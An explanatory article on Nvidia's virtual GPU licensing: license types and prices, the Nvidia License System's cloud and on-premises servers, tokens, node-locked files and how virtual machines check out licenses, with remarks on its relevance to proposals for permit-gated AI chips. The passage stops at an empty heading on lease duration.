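# Nvidia virtual GPU licensing: license servers, leases and the throttling of unlicensed GPUs

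## What a virtual GPU is and why it needs a license

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. GPUs began as hardware for drawing images and now do most of the computation behind artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, also sells software that divides one GPU among several machines, giving each a virtual GPU (vGPU). A machine with a vGPU must hold a valid license, which it normally obtains over a network and has to keep renewing. If it has no valid license, Nvidia's driver (the program through which an operating system controls the GPU) reduces the GPU's performance.

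### How several machines share one GPU

The machines that share the GPU are virtual machines (VMs). A VM is a computer made of software. It has its own operating system and programs, and its user can treat it as an ordinary PC or server, but it runs alongside other VMs on one physical server. The hypervisor is the software that runs the VMs and shares the server's processors, memory and devices among them. Common examples are VMware's vSphere, XenServer and the Linux-based KVM. A firm might keep thirty office desktops on one server, and a cloud company might rent parts of a server to unrelated customers.

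A GPU is awkward to share because it is a separate device with its own memory, and its driver normally controls all of it. Nvidia handles this with two pieces of software. The server's administrator installs the Virtual GPU Manager on the hypervisor, where it creates the vGPUs. A guest driver in each VM's operating system lets programs use the vGPU much as they would use a physical card.

According to Nvidia's *GRID Virtual GPU* (2016), a user guide from when the product was called GRID, the guest driver has direct access to the GPU for everything where speed matters. Only slower management operations pass through the Virtual GPU Manager. Nvidia's later documentation for VMware's hypervisor describes the same arrangement. A program in a VM therefore computes on the physical chip, mostly without involving the host software. The guest driver also requests the license.

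vGPUs get memory and computing power in different ways. When the Virtual GPU Manager creates a vGPU, it sets aside a fixed block of the GPU's memory that only that vGPU can use until it is destroyed. The block's size appears in the vGPU's name. Nvidia's Tesla M60, a server card from 2015, has two GPUs with 8 GB of memory each. Each GPU can hold one M60-8Q vGPU, four M60-2Q vGPUs with 2 GB each, or sixteen vGPUs of the smallest type, with 0.5 GB each. In 2016, all the vGPUs on a GPU had to be the same type, but Nvidia has since allowed different types to be mixed.

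Each vGPU may need all of the chip's computing engines, so the vGPUs usually share them by time-slicing, which means they take turns and each has the engines to itself during its turn. Some newer GPUs also have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which partitions the chip in hardware so that each VM has its own engines and memory bandwidth and all the VMs run in parallel. Nvidia suggests time-slicing for light and moderate AI work, such as running small models, and MIG for customers who need steady performance or stronger isolation from other VMs. With the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, Nvidia introduced a combination of the two, in which several VMs take turns within one hardware partition.

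A virtual GPU can be as large as a whole physical GPU. In Nvidia's *Licensing*, a documentation page for the compute version of the software, the example machine has a vGPU of the type H100-80C, which has the full 80 GB of an H100, a chip for training and running large AI models. Operators who give a whole GPU to one VM this way probably do so for the management features, since a vGPU lets them suspend the VM or move it to another server while it keeps running.

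### Whole GPUs without the sharing software

There are two simpler ways to use a GPU in a server. In GPU pass-through, as Nvidia's guide to vGPU release 20 defines it, the hypervisor bypasses the Virtual GPU Manager and assigns an entire physical GPU to one VM, giving the driver in that VM exclusive use of it. Microsoft calls this DDA and VMware calls it vDGA, and Nvidia treats the terms as equivalent. On bare metal, the operating system and its GPU driver run directly on the server without a hypervisor, as on a home PC.

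An H100 in pass-through and an H100 with one full-size vGPU both give one VM a whole chip, but their licensing differs. The vGPU needs a license, and the driver enforces the requirement. A GPU used without vGPU needs a license for professional 3D graphics but apparently not for ordinary computation. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, writes that standard programs in CUDA (Nvidia's platform for general computation on GPUs) run without a license on bare metal and in pass-through. Rafay is describing another vendor's terms, so its word is not final. If it is right, a company can train AI models on thousands of Nvidia chips without ever dealing with a license server.

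### What the license covers

The license covers software and is separate from ownership of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces August 2016 GRID Software Release* (2016) reported that customers by then bought GPUs for their servers like any other expansion card, while GRID had become software that they licensed. The two are separate even when Nvidia sells them together. Nvidia includes five years of its AI software suite with every H100 in certain card formats, and the customer still owns the H100 after the five years end.

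Nvidia sells vGPU software as four products. A letter at the end of the vGPU's name, such as the Q in M60-2Q, determines which of them a VM needs. Nvidia describes the three graphics products by their users:

- **Virtual Applications (vApps)**, letter A, is for people who use individual programs, or desktop sessions on a shared server, that stream to their own device.
- **Virtual PC (vPC)**, letter B, is for office workers whose whole Windows desktop is a VM, with the usual programs, web browser and video.
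- **RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS)**, letter Q, is for people who need professional graphics applications at full performance.

The fourth, vGPU for Compute, has the letter C and is meant for AI and other computation. Customers get it only as part of Nvidia AI Enterprise, the suite that comes with those H100s. The suite does not cover the other three products, according to a reply in *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. vGPU for Compute was formerly called Virtual Compute Server, and Nvidia's status tool still prints that name on a licensed machine.

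The letters mark commercial categories more than technical ones. A Q-series vGPU can also run CUDA programs on the cards that Nvidia lists for that use, but the list doesn't include the H100, H200 or B200, the chips that AI companies want most. Those chips appear in the documentation for vGPU for Compute, so that product matters most for AI policy.

### From GRID cards to the Nvidia License System

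Nvidia's first vGPUs needed no license. The company launched GRID in 2012 with two server cards, the K1 and K2 (Smith, 2015, *NVIDIA Announces GRID 2.0, Tesla M60 & M6 Server Cards*), and released version 1.0 of the vGPU software in December 2013. Anyone who bought either card could divide it into vGPUs at no further charge.

That changed in September 2015 with GRID 2.0, which came with two new cards, the M60 and M6. Nvidia sold them under the name Tesla, until then its brand for pure computing cards. According to Smith, Nvidia was merging the two lines because cards for virtual desktops and cards for computation no longer differed much as hardware. vGPU became a licensed feature on the Tesla cards. One reader commented under Smith's article that Nvidia was making GRID "a Licensed Upgrade to the base Tesla offering", which seems a fair summary. GRID 2.0 also brought CUDA to vGPUs for the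 first time, though only to the 8 GB type, which takes up a whole GPU.

A virtual GPU needs a license because Nvidia decided to charge for it. Sharing a GPU does not technically require a license, since the K1 and K2 kept running vGPUs without one after Nvidia began requiring it for the Tesla cards.

Nvidia has also changed its policy on machines that have no license. In the August 2016 edition of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), an unlicensed vGPU on an M60 was limited to three frames per second, among other restrictions. Three months later, in the edition for GRID 4.1 of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), the same vGPU and card ran at full capability without a license, with only a warning to Windows users. The limits later returned, and in an Nvidia guide copyrighted 2017–2023, vGPUs run at reduced capability until they obtain a license. Today a VM starts at full capability and loses it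 if no license arrives within 20 minutes. Nvidia could loosen and tighten the rule on cards it had already sold because its software, not the chip, imposes the limits.

The licenses came from a license server, a program that customers ran on their own network. A VM borrowed a license when it started and returned it when it shut down, which is still the default. Nvidia lists thirteen releases of this server between September 2017 and May 2023, two of which it withdrew. Release 2019.05 had a fault that kept VMs from obtaining or renewing licenses, and the repaired version did not come out until December 2019. Release 2020.11 had problems with backup servers and with the setting for how long a VM may keep a license.

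The replacement is the Nvidia License System (NLS), whose version 1.0 Nvidia dates to August 2021. NLS works with vGPU software from release 13.0 onward. The old server still worked with releases 13 and 14, so customers running those releases could use either. Like its predecessor, NLS lends licenses from a common pool, and Nvidia states in its FAQ that enforcement has stayed the same. Customers can now choose where the server runs. They can still keep it in their own data center, as a Delegated License Service (DLS), or they can use a Cloud License Service (CLS), which Nvidia hosts and manages.

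Nvidia retired the old server on July 31, 2023, to coincide with the end of support for vGPU release 11, which could use only that server. (The list of questions, last updated in April 2026, still describes the date as approaching. Nvidia's documentation contains many such outdated statements.) Retirement ended updates, security fixes, downloads and technical support, and customers could no longer change the licenses on an old server. But Nvidia did not switch off the existing servers, and it may have had little choice, since they were on its customers' premises. According to Nvidia's end-of-life notice, they continue to work in a read-only mode, and customers can still convert them to NLS.

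Nvidia has released new versions of the vGPU software quickly since then. Its *Updates by Release* covers releases 20.0 to 20.3, and in documentation dated November 5, 2026, Nvidia already mentions 21.1 in the title of a known problem with moving VMs to a host that runs 21.0. Release 20.0 ended support for two older cards, the Tesla V100, once Nvidia's leading AI chip, and the M10, one of the early cards with licensed vGPUs. Owners can keep using these cards, but not with current vGPU software.

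Nvidia's vGPU licensing is relevant to AI policy researchers because some of them have proposed that AI chips should slow down or stop unless they have a current permit to operate. Nvidia already uses a similar system for commercial purposes on some of the same chips. If a virtual machine (VM) with vGPU for Compute loses contact with its license server for longer than a grace period, its GPU begins to lose capability and recovers only when the VM obtains a license again. The grace period is seven days by default with a Cloud License Service (CLS) server.

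## Which uses need a license and how licenses are counted

An unlicensed GPU loses capability only for uses where the driver enforces the license. Some other uses require a license only under Nvidia's end-user license agreement (EULA), so the GPU works normally without one.

### Where the driver enforces the license

Nvidia publishes a table showing which license each type of deployment needs and how Nvidia enforces it. The version for vGPU release 20.0 leaves out vGPU for Compute, which Nvidia covers in its AI Enterprise documentation. Together the rules are:

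| Use of the GPU | License needed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A-series vGPU | vApps | Driver for one user, contract for the rest |
| B-series vGPU | vPC or vWS | Driver |
| Q-series vGPU | vWS | Driver |
| C-series vGPU | AI Enterprise | Driver |
| Whole GPU, professional 3D graphics | vWS | Driver |
| Whole GPU, ordinary PC applications | vApps | Contract only |
| Microsoft RemoteFX vGPU | vPC | Contract only |

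A whole GPU here means one in pass-through or on bare metal. RemoteFX is Microsoft's own technology for sharing graphics hardware among VMs.

Many people can use one A-series VM at the same time, each in a separate session, and each of them needs a vApps license. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16, the software enforces only one of those licenses per VM, so Nvidia relies on the contract for the rest.

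The driver works out a vGPU's license type from its profile. A whole GPU has no profile, so the administrator has to choose the type. In release 16, they do this by setting FeatureType to 2 for vWS or 0 for vApps. The driver apparently doesn't check what kind of work the GPU is used for. In the template for the Linux configuration file, Nvidia describes the value 0 as the "unlicensed state", which suggests that the driver treats a whole GPU the same way whether it has a vApps license or no license. That would explain why Nvidia relies on the contract to require a license for this use.

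The cheaper license, vApps, offers less functionality than vWS. In release 20.0, a whole GPU with a vApps license supports one display, of at most 1280×1024 pixels on Windows or 2560×1600 on Linux, while one with a vWS license supports four displays of 5120×2880.

Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about enforcement. In its packaging and pricing guide for the graphics products, Nvidia writes that vGPU software runs "with or without a valid license server connection" and presents the server as a tool for tracking usage. This sounds like the policy of late 2016, when unlicensed vGPUs kept their full capability, but the same guide lists Blackwell cards, which came out years later. Unlicensed vGPUs do still run today, but slowly, so the enforcement table is the safer guide for planning.

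### Where only the contract applies

When only the contract requires a license, the machine never takes one from a server, and the driver does not reduce performance, as Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ* confirms. A customer with only such deployments does not need a license server but still has to buy the licenses.

In contract-only deployments, the command `nvidia-smi -q`, which prints a GPU's details, lists the product as licensed even though the machine has not checked out a license. An administrator therefore can't treat that status as proof of purchase. On a machine with a compute vGPU and a real license, the status line also gives an expiry date, which is better evidence, but an auditor would still need to compare purchase records with actual use.

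Nvidia's software license agreement (Nvidia, 2026) allows Nvidia or an independent auditor to audit a customer once a year, or more often after finding a violation. Customers must keep records for the length of the agreement and three years afterward. A customer who has paid too little owes the difference plus interest of up to 1.5% a month, and must also cover reasonable audit costs if the shortfall exceeds 5%. The agreement's general cap on damages does not apply to breaches of the license terms. The agreement also forbids customers to bypass technical limits in the software, so defeating the driver's enforcement is a breach of contract.

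In its terms for vGPU products, Nvidia (2024) also requires companies that offer vGPUs to others as a service to report how many users they have enabled and for what dates. Nvidia can request this report by email up to once a month.

These terms are common in business software. They enforce licensing more slowly than the driver does, since an audit finds a missing license months or years later, and they depend on the customer keeping honest records.

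### Computation on a whole GPU

The enforcement table has no row for ordinary computation on a whole GPU. Nvidia's page on the AI Enterprise license system gives some support to Rafay's claim that CUDA programs run on a whole GPU without a license. According to that page, customers need to install the system only if they use the vGPU for Compute drivers. The rest of the suite runs whether or not it can reach a license server.

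A more direct answer comes from the thread *Nvidia A10 on bare metal* on Nvidia's developer forum. The user muhammad.ahmed4 asked whether a planned Linux server without a hypervisor would need any vGPU license to run language models and other CUDA programs on an A10 card. MarkusHoHo, who seems to answer on Nvidia's behalf, replied that it would not need a virtualization license and referred the user to a sales partner for the other questions.

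Nvidia writes in the release 20.0 guide that a physical GPU on bare metal requires a vWS license, which appears to contradict this. But that guide covers only the graphics products, and in its enforcement table Nvidia ties the requirement to professional 3D graphics. The drivers also differ. According to Nvidia's licensing FAQ, the drivers anyone can download from its website are meant for computation or workstations, while the vGPU graphics drivers are available only through its licensing portal.

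A bare-metal server can still need a license, because the AI Enterprise license also covers software unrelated to GPU sharing. Nvidia's *Overview* of the suite lists NIM (packaged services for running AI models), software branches with long-term support, and technical support among the things only paying customers get. A company that runs this software on bare metal needs a license for every GPU in the server. No driver checks for these licenses, but Nvidia can restrict who downloads the software.

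Some of Nvidia's largest systems do not support vGPUs, so the driver never checks for a compute license on them. Rafay's *When Do You Need an NVIDIA AI Enterprise License with GPU Virtualization* lists the GH200 and GB200, which combine Nvidia CPUs and GPUs, as bare metal only. Nvidia's licensing system is less useful as a model for AI policy because it does not enforce licenses for computation on whole GPUs.

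### GPUs that come with a subscription

Of the H100s, only the PCIe and NVL cards come with a five-year AI Enterprise subscription. The H200 NVL also includes five years, and the A800 40GB Active includes three, although Nvidia lists the A800 with five in a footnote to its price list. DGX systems, Nvidia's complete AI servers, include the suite if they use Hopper chips, but buyers of the newer Blackwell DGX systems must purchase it separately.

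The customer activates an included subscription with the card's serial number and may use the software only in the certified system that contains the card. The term begins 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server's manufacturer, and the customer cannot change that date, so a card stored for a year after shipment loses about nine months of its subscription.

### What counts as one license

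Nvidia sells the three graphics products per concurrent user, which for virtual desktops means per running VM. In an example from Nvidia's FAQ, a company with 500 users, 300 of them connected to desktops at the same time, needs 300 vPC or vWS licenses. But Nvidia adds that each desktop needs a license once it is running, so 300 licenses are enough only if the other 200 VMs are off.

For applications and shared desktops, where one VM serves many people, Nvidia counts licenses by the number of users connected at once. A company with 1,000 such users, of whom at most 600 are connected at the same time, needs 600 vApps licenses. The more expensive licenses also cover some of the uses of the cheaper ones. A vWS license works for a B-series vGPU, and both vPC and vWS include the right to use vApps.

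A VM with several Q-series vGPUs needs only one vWS license, but vGPU for Compute requires a license for each vGPU, even when several belong to the same VM.

Nvidia sells AI Enterprise as a whole per GPU. Nvidia's *Terminology* defines this as the physical GPUs that the software uses on the customer's own premises, or the GPUs attached to a rented cloud machine. A card with four GPUs needs four licenses, and a server without a GPU needs one.

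It is not obvious how a license per physical GPU fits with a license per vGPU. Nvidia writes that the software enforces one license for each vGPU assigned to a VM, and in the next sentence that this license "covers up to 16 vGPU instances on a single GPU". There are two ways to read this:

- The customer buys one license per physical GPU, and it covers all the vGPUs on that GPU, up to sixteen. Each VM still has to obtain a license from the server for each of its vGPUs.
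- The customer buys one license per vGPU, and sixteen is simply the largest number of vGPUs that fit on a GPU. Rafay reads the rule this way.

The first reading seems more likely because it matches the definition in Nvidia's license agreement, which counts physical GPUs, and uses "covers" in its normal sense. But a reseller could base a quote on either reading, and the difference in price is large.

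### Prices and an example

Nvidia's *Pricing* gives these list prices for AI Enterprise, with support included:

| Term | List price per GPU | Education and startup price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4,500 | $1,125 |
| 3 years | $13,500 | $3,375 |
| 5 years | $18,000 | $4,500 |
| Perpetual, with 5 years of support | $22,500 | $5,625 |

On the large public clouds the suite costs $1 per GPU per hour. At that rate, an annual subscription is cheaper for a customer who needs a GPU for more than 4,500 hours a year, or about half the time.

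The graphics products cost far less. Nvidia suggests annual prices of $10 per concurrent user for vApps, $50 for vPC and $250 for vWS, though resellers set the final price. Perpetual licenses cost $20, $100 and $450, plus a yearly support fee that the buyer must pay for the first five years. Nvidia also offers free 90-day trials of the graphics products for up to 128 users.

Suppose a company has a server with four GPUs that support both compute and workstation vGPUs. It divides each GPU into four vGPUs and assigns one vGPU to each of sixteen VMs.

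If the VMs do AI work, each needs a license for its C-series vGPU, so the license server must be able to supply sixteen licenses at once. Under the first reading of Nvidia's rule, the company buys four AI Enterprise licenses, one for each physical GPU, for $18,000 a year, while under the second it buys sixteen for $72,000 a year. If the four GPUs were H100 NVL cards, their included subscriptions would cover all sixteen vGPUs under the first reading but only four under the second.

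If the company uses the server for workstations instead, it needs sixteen vWS licenses, which cost $4,000 a year in total at the suggested price. It would need only ten if no more than ten workstations ever ran at the same time, or eight if it rearranged the server into eight VMs with two Q-series vGPUs each. Rearranging the server this way for compute would save nothing, because each of the sixteen vGPUs would still need a license.

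The company could also skip vGPUs, pass each GPU through to a single VM and run its own CUDA programs. It would then have four VMs instead of sixteen and would not need to buy licenses.

### When the profile does not match the license

A customer can buy enough licenses and still end up with unlicensed machines, often because an administrator creates vGPUs of a type that the licenses don't cover. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* gives the example of a company that has only vApps or vPC licenses but assigns Q-series profiles to its VMs. The driver requests a vWS license for a Q-series vGPU. The server has none, so the VM stays unlicensed even though the server works and has other licenses available.

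The fix is to change the profile to an A or B type, or to buy vWS licenses. Finding the cause can take longer. The VM's log may contain a message about an "insufficient count for the requested feature", which is easy to mistake for a general shortage of licenses. Another message refers to a "product UNKNOWN". Nvidia recommends checking the profile against the license type, and it is sensible to do this before looking for network faults.

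### Omniverse no longer needs a license

In May 2026, Nvidia dropped the license requirement for production use of Omniverse, its software for building 3D simulations such as digital models of factories. StorageReview's *nvidia quietly makes omniverse free for production use* (2026) reports that companies previously needed an AI Enterprise subscription to use Omniverse in production, although developers could already use it for free. Developers may now also redistribute software that they build with it.

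Omniverse used to use the same Nvidia License System as vGPUs. Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)* now says that customers no longer need the Omniverse license server, and keeps the old instructions only for reference. Customers still have to buy AI Enterprise to get Nvidia's technical support. Nvidia refers those without it to its developer forum and a Discord chat group.

Nvidia updated its licensing pages and announced the change in a short forum post on July 1, which had no replies two days later. Other pages are still out of date. For example, Nvidia's list of AI Enterprise terms still requires an Omniverse license for certain servers without a GPU.

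## How licenses get from Nvidia to the customer's machines

Suppose an engineering company buys 100 one-year licenses for RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS). It wants 60 for VMs at its head office, which has internet access, and 35 for a factory whose network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the outside world. The last five are for single machines at test sites with no network at all. The Nvidia License System (NLS) has a different route for each group. These are the items that pass along the way in the current release, NLS 4.0:

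| Item | Who issues it | How long it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Nvidia | The term the customer bought |
| License file for a DLS | Nvidia's portal | Up to 3 years from download |
| Client configuration token | The portal for a CLS, the appliance for a DLS | 12 years by default |
| Lease | The license server | A short period that the customer can set |
| Node-locked license file | Nvidia's portal | Until the entitlement ends |

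### The entitlement and the allocation

After a company buys licenses, an entitlement appears in its account on the Nvidia Licensing Portal, the website where customers manage their licenses. The entitlement is Nvidia's record of which licenses the company bought, how many, and for how long. A large company can divide its entitlements among "virtual groups" so that each department's administrators can access only their department's entitlements.

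The administrator then creates a license allocation, a set of licenses from the entitlement for one use. They give it a name and description and choose the products and quantities. The engineering company would create three allocations, of 60, 35 and 5 licenses. The administrator has not yet downloaded any files from the portal, and no machine can use a license.

Before NLS 4.0, Nvidia called the allocation a "license server", although it is a list of licenses, not the program that lends them. Many of Nvidia's pages still use the old term, so an instruction to "download the license server" means downloading that list as a file.

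In its release notes for NLS 4.0, Nvidia also announced that it had removed the "advanced" leasing mode. That mode let a customer split one allocation into several pools, for example to keep some licenses in reserve for people doing critical work. Nvidia has converted the allocations that used it to the standard mode, which has no separate pools. A customer who wants a reserve now presumably needs a separate allocation for it. At the factory that could mean running a second license server, since each on-premises server holds only one allocation.

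No later step in the process can extend the entitlement. A machine that takes a license on the entitlement's last day may be unable to renew that license, even if the company has already bought an entitlement for the following year. Nvidia advises customers to make sure that machines take their licenses at least a day earlier.

### Nvidia's server and the customer's own server

For the head office, the administrator selects "Deploy to CLS" (Cloud License Service) on the portal. CLS is part of the portal, so the company doesn't download a license file. The company doesn't maintain the server and can't restart it. Every VM must reach Nvidia's servers over the internet, so the company has to open ports 443 and 80 in its firewall and allow the traffic through any proxy server.

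The factory needs a Delegated License Service (DLS). Nvidia supplies this as an appliance, a ready-made software package that the company runs as a VM, in a container, or on a Linux server. As a VM, it needs at least four virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 15 GB of disk space, according to Nvidia's user guide for NLS 3.6.1. It also needs a fixed network address and an accurate clock. The factory's VMs connect to the DLS over the local network.

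A DLS has no link to Nvidia, even at a site with internet access. An administrator has to download the files from one web page and upload them to another. If the company later adds licenses to the allocation, the DLS cannot lend them until someone downloads and installs a new file.

Nvidia recommends considering a CLS wherever the customer's IT policy allows it, mainly because it takes much less work to set up. A customer can use both kinds of server at once, with a separate allocation and token for each.

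The choice also determines whether Nvidia can see the lease records, which list each machine's host name and network addresses. A CLS keeps them on Nvidia's portal, while a DLS keeps them on the customer's appliance. Nvidia therefore knows how many licenses a DLS may lend, but not how many it is lending or to which machines.

In NLS 3.6.1, the portal blocks an administrator from detaching an allocation from a CLS while machines hold licenses from it. The portal allows the same operation for a DLS because it can't check whether the licenses are in use. If they are, the administrator finds out only when the appliance rejects the next license file.

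### Registering a DLS on an isolated network

The portal needs a record of a DLS before it will issue a license file for it. Normally the appliance produces a small file that identifies it, and the administrator uploads this file to the portal. On an air-gapped network they copy the details by hand. Under NLS 4.0, the steps in Nvidia's quick start guide come down to this:

1. On the appliance's home page, select "Pre-register DLS appliance" and confirm. This step is irreversible, and the appliance signs the administrator out.
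2. Sign in again and write down the appliance's ID, name and description.
3. On a computer with internet access, open the allocation on the portal and select "Deploy to DLS", then the air-gapped option. Enter the details from step 2.
4. Tick two boxes, one acknowledging that the license file is valid for up to three years from download, and one acknowledging that the portal will not provide this first file again.
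5. Download the license file, which has the extension .bin and a maximum size of 20 MB, and carry it to the isolated network.
6. On the appliance, select the file and then "Install allocation". Check that the products and quantities are correct.

Nvidia ends its list of steps at the download and says that no additional installation steps are required. That can only be true of the portal, since a separate part of the same guide explains how to install the file on the appliance.

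The company should keep a copy of the first file until the appliance has accepted it. Losing the file is a small problem on a connected network, but on an offline network the portal treats the first download as final. A company that lost the file would probably have to delete the appliance's record from the portal and start again, or ask Nvidia for help.

### License files that last three years

Nvidia introduced the three-year limit with DLS 3.4.0. In the release notes, Nvidia gives no reason beyond a "security policy" of renewing the file every three years. The period starts when the file is downloaded, so a file that the factory installs six months later has two and a half years left. The words "up to" in the newer acknowledgement may refer to entitlements that end sooner.

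The lack of contact with a DLS is a plausible reason for the limit. If a customer deletes a DLS from the portal, Nvidia returns its licenses to the entitlement, so that a customer whose appliance has broken down does not lose them. But the portal cannot confirm that the appliance has stopped working, so a customer could in principle leave it running and install the same licenses on a second one. Because the license file expires, this double use is limited to three years.

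The limit matters most for perpetual licenses, because without it an isolated site might never need to return to the portal except to change the allocation or move to a newer version.

Customers can't easily avoid the limit by keeping an old DLS, because VMs with vGPU software 18.0 or later can't get licenses from a DLS older than 3.4. After upgrading the DLS, customers have to install a new license file.

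The portal displays the file's validity period after the download, but Nvidia does not describe what the appliance does when that period ends. The appliance most likely stops issuing and renewing licenses. Each VM would then keep its license until its current lease ran out, after which the driver would treat the VM as unlicensed. But the appliance might instead keep renewing existing leases and refuse only new ones.

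Probably no customer has had a three-year file lapse yet. DLS 3.4.0 includes a version of Docker released in December 2024, so the first of these files should not lapse before December 2027. An administrator who installs a new file before the old one ends gets a new three-year period and avoids a lapse.

### The client configuration token

A client configuration token, a small file with the extension .tok, identifies the server from which a VM gets its license. For a CLS, the administrator creates the token on the portal. For a DLS, the administrator creates it on the appliance, without contacting Nvidia, and chooses the address and port that the VMs will use.

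The administrator copies the token to a particular folder in each VM and restarts Nvidia's licensing service. The same token works for all 60 VMs at the head office. The company can keep it in a shared network folder or include it in the master image it uses to create new VMs. If a folder contains more than one token, the driver uses the newest.

When a VM starts, its driver sends the server a license request along with data from the token. If a suitable license is available, the server grants the VM a lease, which is a loan of the license for a limited time.

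Tokens were valid for 30 days in NLS 1.0 and six months in NLS 1.0.1. Since NLS 1.1, the default has been 12 years. In NLS 4.0, an administrator can choose a different expiry date or, on a DLS, create a token that never expires. vGPU releases 13.0 to 13.7 and 15.0 to 15.2 do not recognize expiry dates more than 12 years ahead, so customers with those drivers should keep the default.

An expired token mainly affects new VMs. A new VM checks the token's validity once, and according to Nvidia's FAQ, the token then stays valid for the lifetime of that VM, even after restarts. If a company's master image still contains an expired token, its existing VMs keep working, but every new VM created from that image fails to get a license.

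A token also expires independently of the entitlement and the lease. If the engineering company created its tokens in December 2026, they would be valid until December 2038. But its one-year entitlement would end in 2027, and the server would then have no licenses to lend. If the company renewed its purchase, the VMs could presumably keep using the same tokens.

### Node-locked licenses for machines without a network

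The five machines at the test sites can't reach any server, so each needs a node-locked license, a license file for one particular machine. Drivers have supported these files since vGPU release 15.0.

In earlier NLS releases, the customer first had to set up a license server in node-locked mode and could not change the mode afterward. NLS 4.0 lets the administrator create the license files directly from an allocation on the portal and return any unused licenses to the entitlement at the same time.

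Nvidia ties each license file to the machine's MAC address, the identifier of its network adapter. In the procedure for NLS 3.6.1, the administrator enters the addresses of all the machines, selects the product and downloads a ZIP archive. The archive contains one license file per machine and an index that matches files to addresses. The administrator copies the right file to each machine and restarts it, and the driver reads the license from the local disk.

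A MAC address identifies a VM only weakly, because the VM's network adapter is software and an administrator can usually set its address in the hypervisor. Two VMs on separate networks could have the same address and use copies of the same file. Nvidia mentions no other identifier, so it may be relying on its license agreement to prevent this.

A node-locked file has two dates. The first is the deadline for installing it, which by default is one year after the file is created. Nvidia says this helps prevent misuse of files that customers leave lying around. The administrator can choose another deadline or select "no expiry", which sets the date to December 31, 2105. The second date is when the license itself expires, which is always when the entitlement ends. Once the driver has accepted the file, the installation deadline no longer matters. The five test machines would keep their licenses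 until the company's year ended and would then need new files.

The company cannot reliably withdraw a node-locked license. In NLS 3.6.1, an administrator can "forcibly release" one on the license server any number of times, but this changes only the server's records. The test machine has no network connection, so the change does not reach it. Nvidia describes no way to cancel the file remotely, so the machine would presumably keep working until the entitlement ended, even if the company gave the same license to another machine.

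Nvidia also implies that a machine can release a node-locked license by shutting down cleanly. It is hard to see how that would work without a network, and the passage may be left over from instructions for ordinary leases.

### What protects the files and where trust rests

All traffic between VMs and either kind of license server is encrypted with HTTPS, so someone who intercepts it can't simply read or change the license requests. HTTPS doesn't protect the files, which sit on machines that the customer controls.

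The token is probably signed but not encrypted. VMware, whose private AI platform uses these tokens, describes them as JSON Web Tokens, a common format that normally ends with a digital signature. A signature shows whether someone has altered the contents but does not hide them. VMware suggests decoding a token to check its expiry date and the server's address.

Many VMs can share a token, so it doesn't identify the machine requesting a license. Nvidia describes no further check that a machine belongs to the customer. An outsider with a copy of the head office's token could probably take licenses from the company's pool over the internet, so the company should protect the file like a password. At the factory, an outsider would also need access to the local network.

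Nvidia does not document the format of its license files. It presumably signs them, since customers could otherwise change the number of licenses. There is more evidence that Nvidia protects the DLS itself against copying. If an administrator restores an earlier snapshot of the appliance after a failed upgrade, the appliance detects a change in the underlying infrastructure and stops creating client configuration tokens. To restore normal operation, the administrator has to download a reset token from the portal and upload it to the appliance.

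Time limits also depend on accurate clocks. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a VM gets no license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. Nvidia intends this check to stop people from setting clocks back, but a common cause of failure is a machine that missed a daylight saving time change. The check is stronger with a CLS, because Nvidia runs the server's clock. At the factory, the factory's owner controls both clocks and could defeat the check by setting them back together, though the appliance may have other defenses that Nvidia does not describe.

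On Windows, licensing also relies on certificates that Microsoft distributes. Nvidia's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* covers air-gapped machines that lack the root certificates Windows normally receives through updates. Without them, Windows can't verify the timestamps on Nvidia's software signatures. The driver then fails to create the folder for the token, and the VM gets no license even if the DLS works, the license file is valid, and the administrator creates the folder and copies a valid token into it.

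Nvidia restricts access to the software inside the DLS, but the appliance contains open-source libraries whose licenses require Nvidia to let customers replace them. The VM version therefore has an account with the privileges needed to do this. A customer who changes these libraries loses Nvidia's technical support for that DLS.

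## How a virtual machine leases, renews and returns a license

After an administrator has copied the client configuration token to a VM, a background service included with the guest driver takes a license when the VM starts, renews it while the VM runs and returns it at shutdown. The service is NvDisplayContainer on Windows and nvidia-gridd on Linux.

### From boot to checkout

Taking a license from the server is known as a checkout. According to Nvidia's client guide for vGPU release 16, which covers the three graphics products, a VM normally does this while it boots, before anyone logs in. The steps are roughly these:

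1. The VM boots and the driver loads.
2. The service reads its settings from the registry on Windows or from the file `/etc/nvidia/gridd.conf` on Linux. It then looks for the token, by default in a folder named `ClientConfigToken`.
3. The service uses the token to find the license server and connects to it over port 443. The VM authenticates itself. A new VM also registers with the server, which it does only once.
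4. The service requests a license of the type that the vGPU's profile requires. The server identifies the VM by the first valid MAC address it finds, unless the administrator has chosen an address with the setting LicenseHostId.
5. If a suitable license is free, the server grants a lease.

A VM can also take a license when a user logs in and return it at logout, if the setting EnableLicenseOnLogin is 1. This would suit a company whose desktops run all day but are used for only part of it, since idle desktops would not hold licenses. Nvidia describes the setting in an edition of the client guide that still uses the name Virtual Compute Server, but the release 16 guide leaves it out, so an administrator should check that their driver supports it.

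AI clusters often run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Nvidia's GPU Operator can install the guest driver there, with the token and `gridd.conf` stored in a Kubernetes resource. Nvidia warns in its AI Enterprise documentation that rerunning the installer does not change existing license settings, so to replace a token, the administrator creates a new resource and points the GPU Operator to it. The GPU Operator then redeploys the driver on the cluster's machines in sequence.

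Nvidia says only that the service retries a failed checkout "periodically", but sample logs in the release 16 guide give an idea of the timing. In one log, a VM starts while the server is unreachable and records six failures, 12 to 18 seconds apart, before it gets a license. In another, the server has no licenses left and the failures are about 100 seconds apart. Both logs date from October 2018, before NLS existed, so current drivers may use different intervals.

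The 20 minutes that a VM has after boot should be enough to get a license, even when many VMs start at once. In Nvidia's tests with simulated clients, a CLS took ten minutes to process the requests that 10,000 VMs sent within 200 seconds.

### How long a lease lasts

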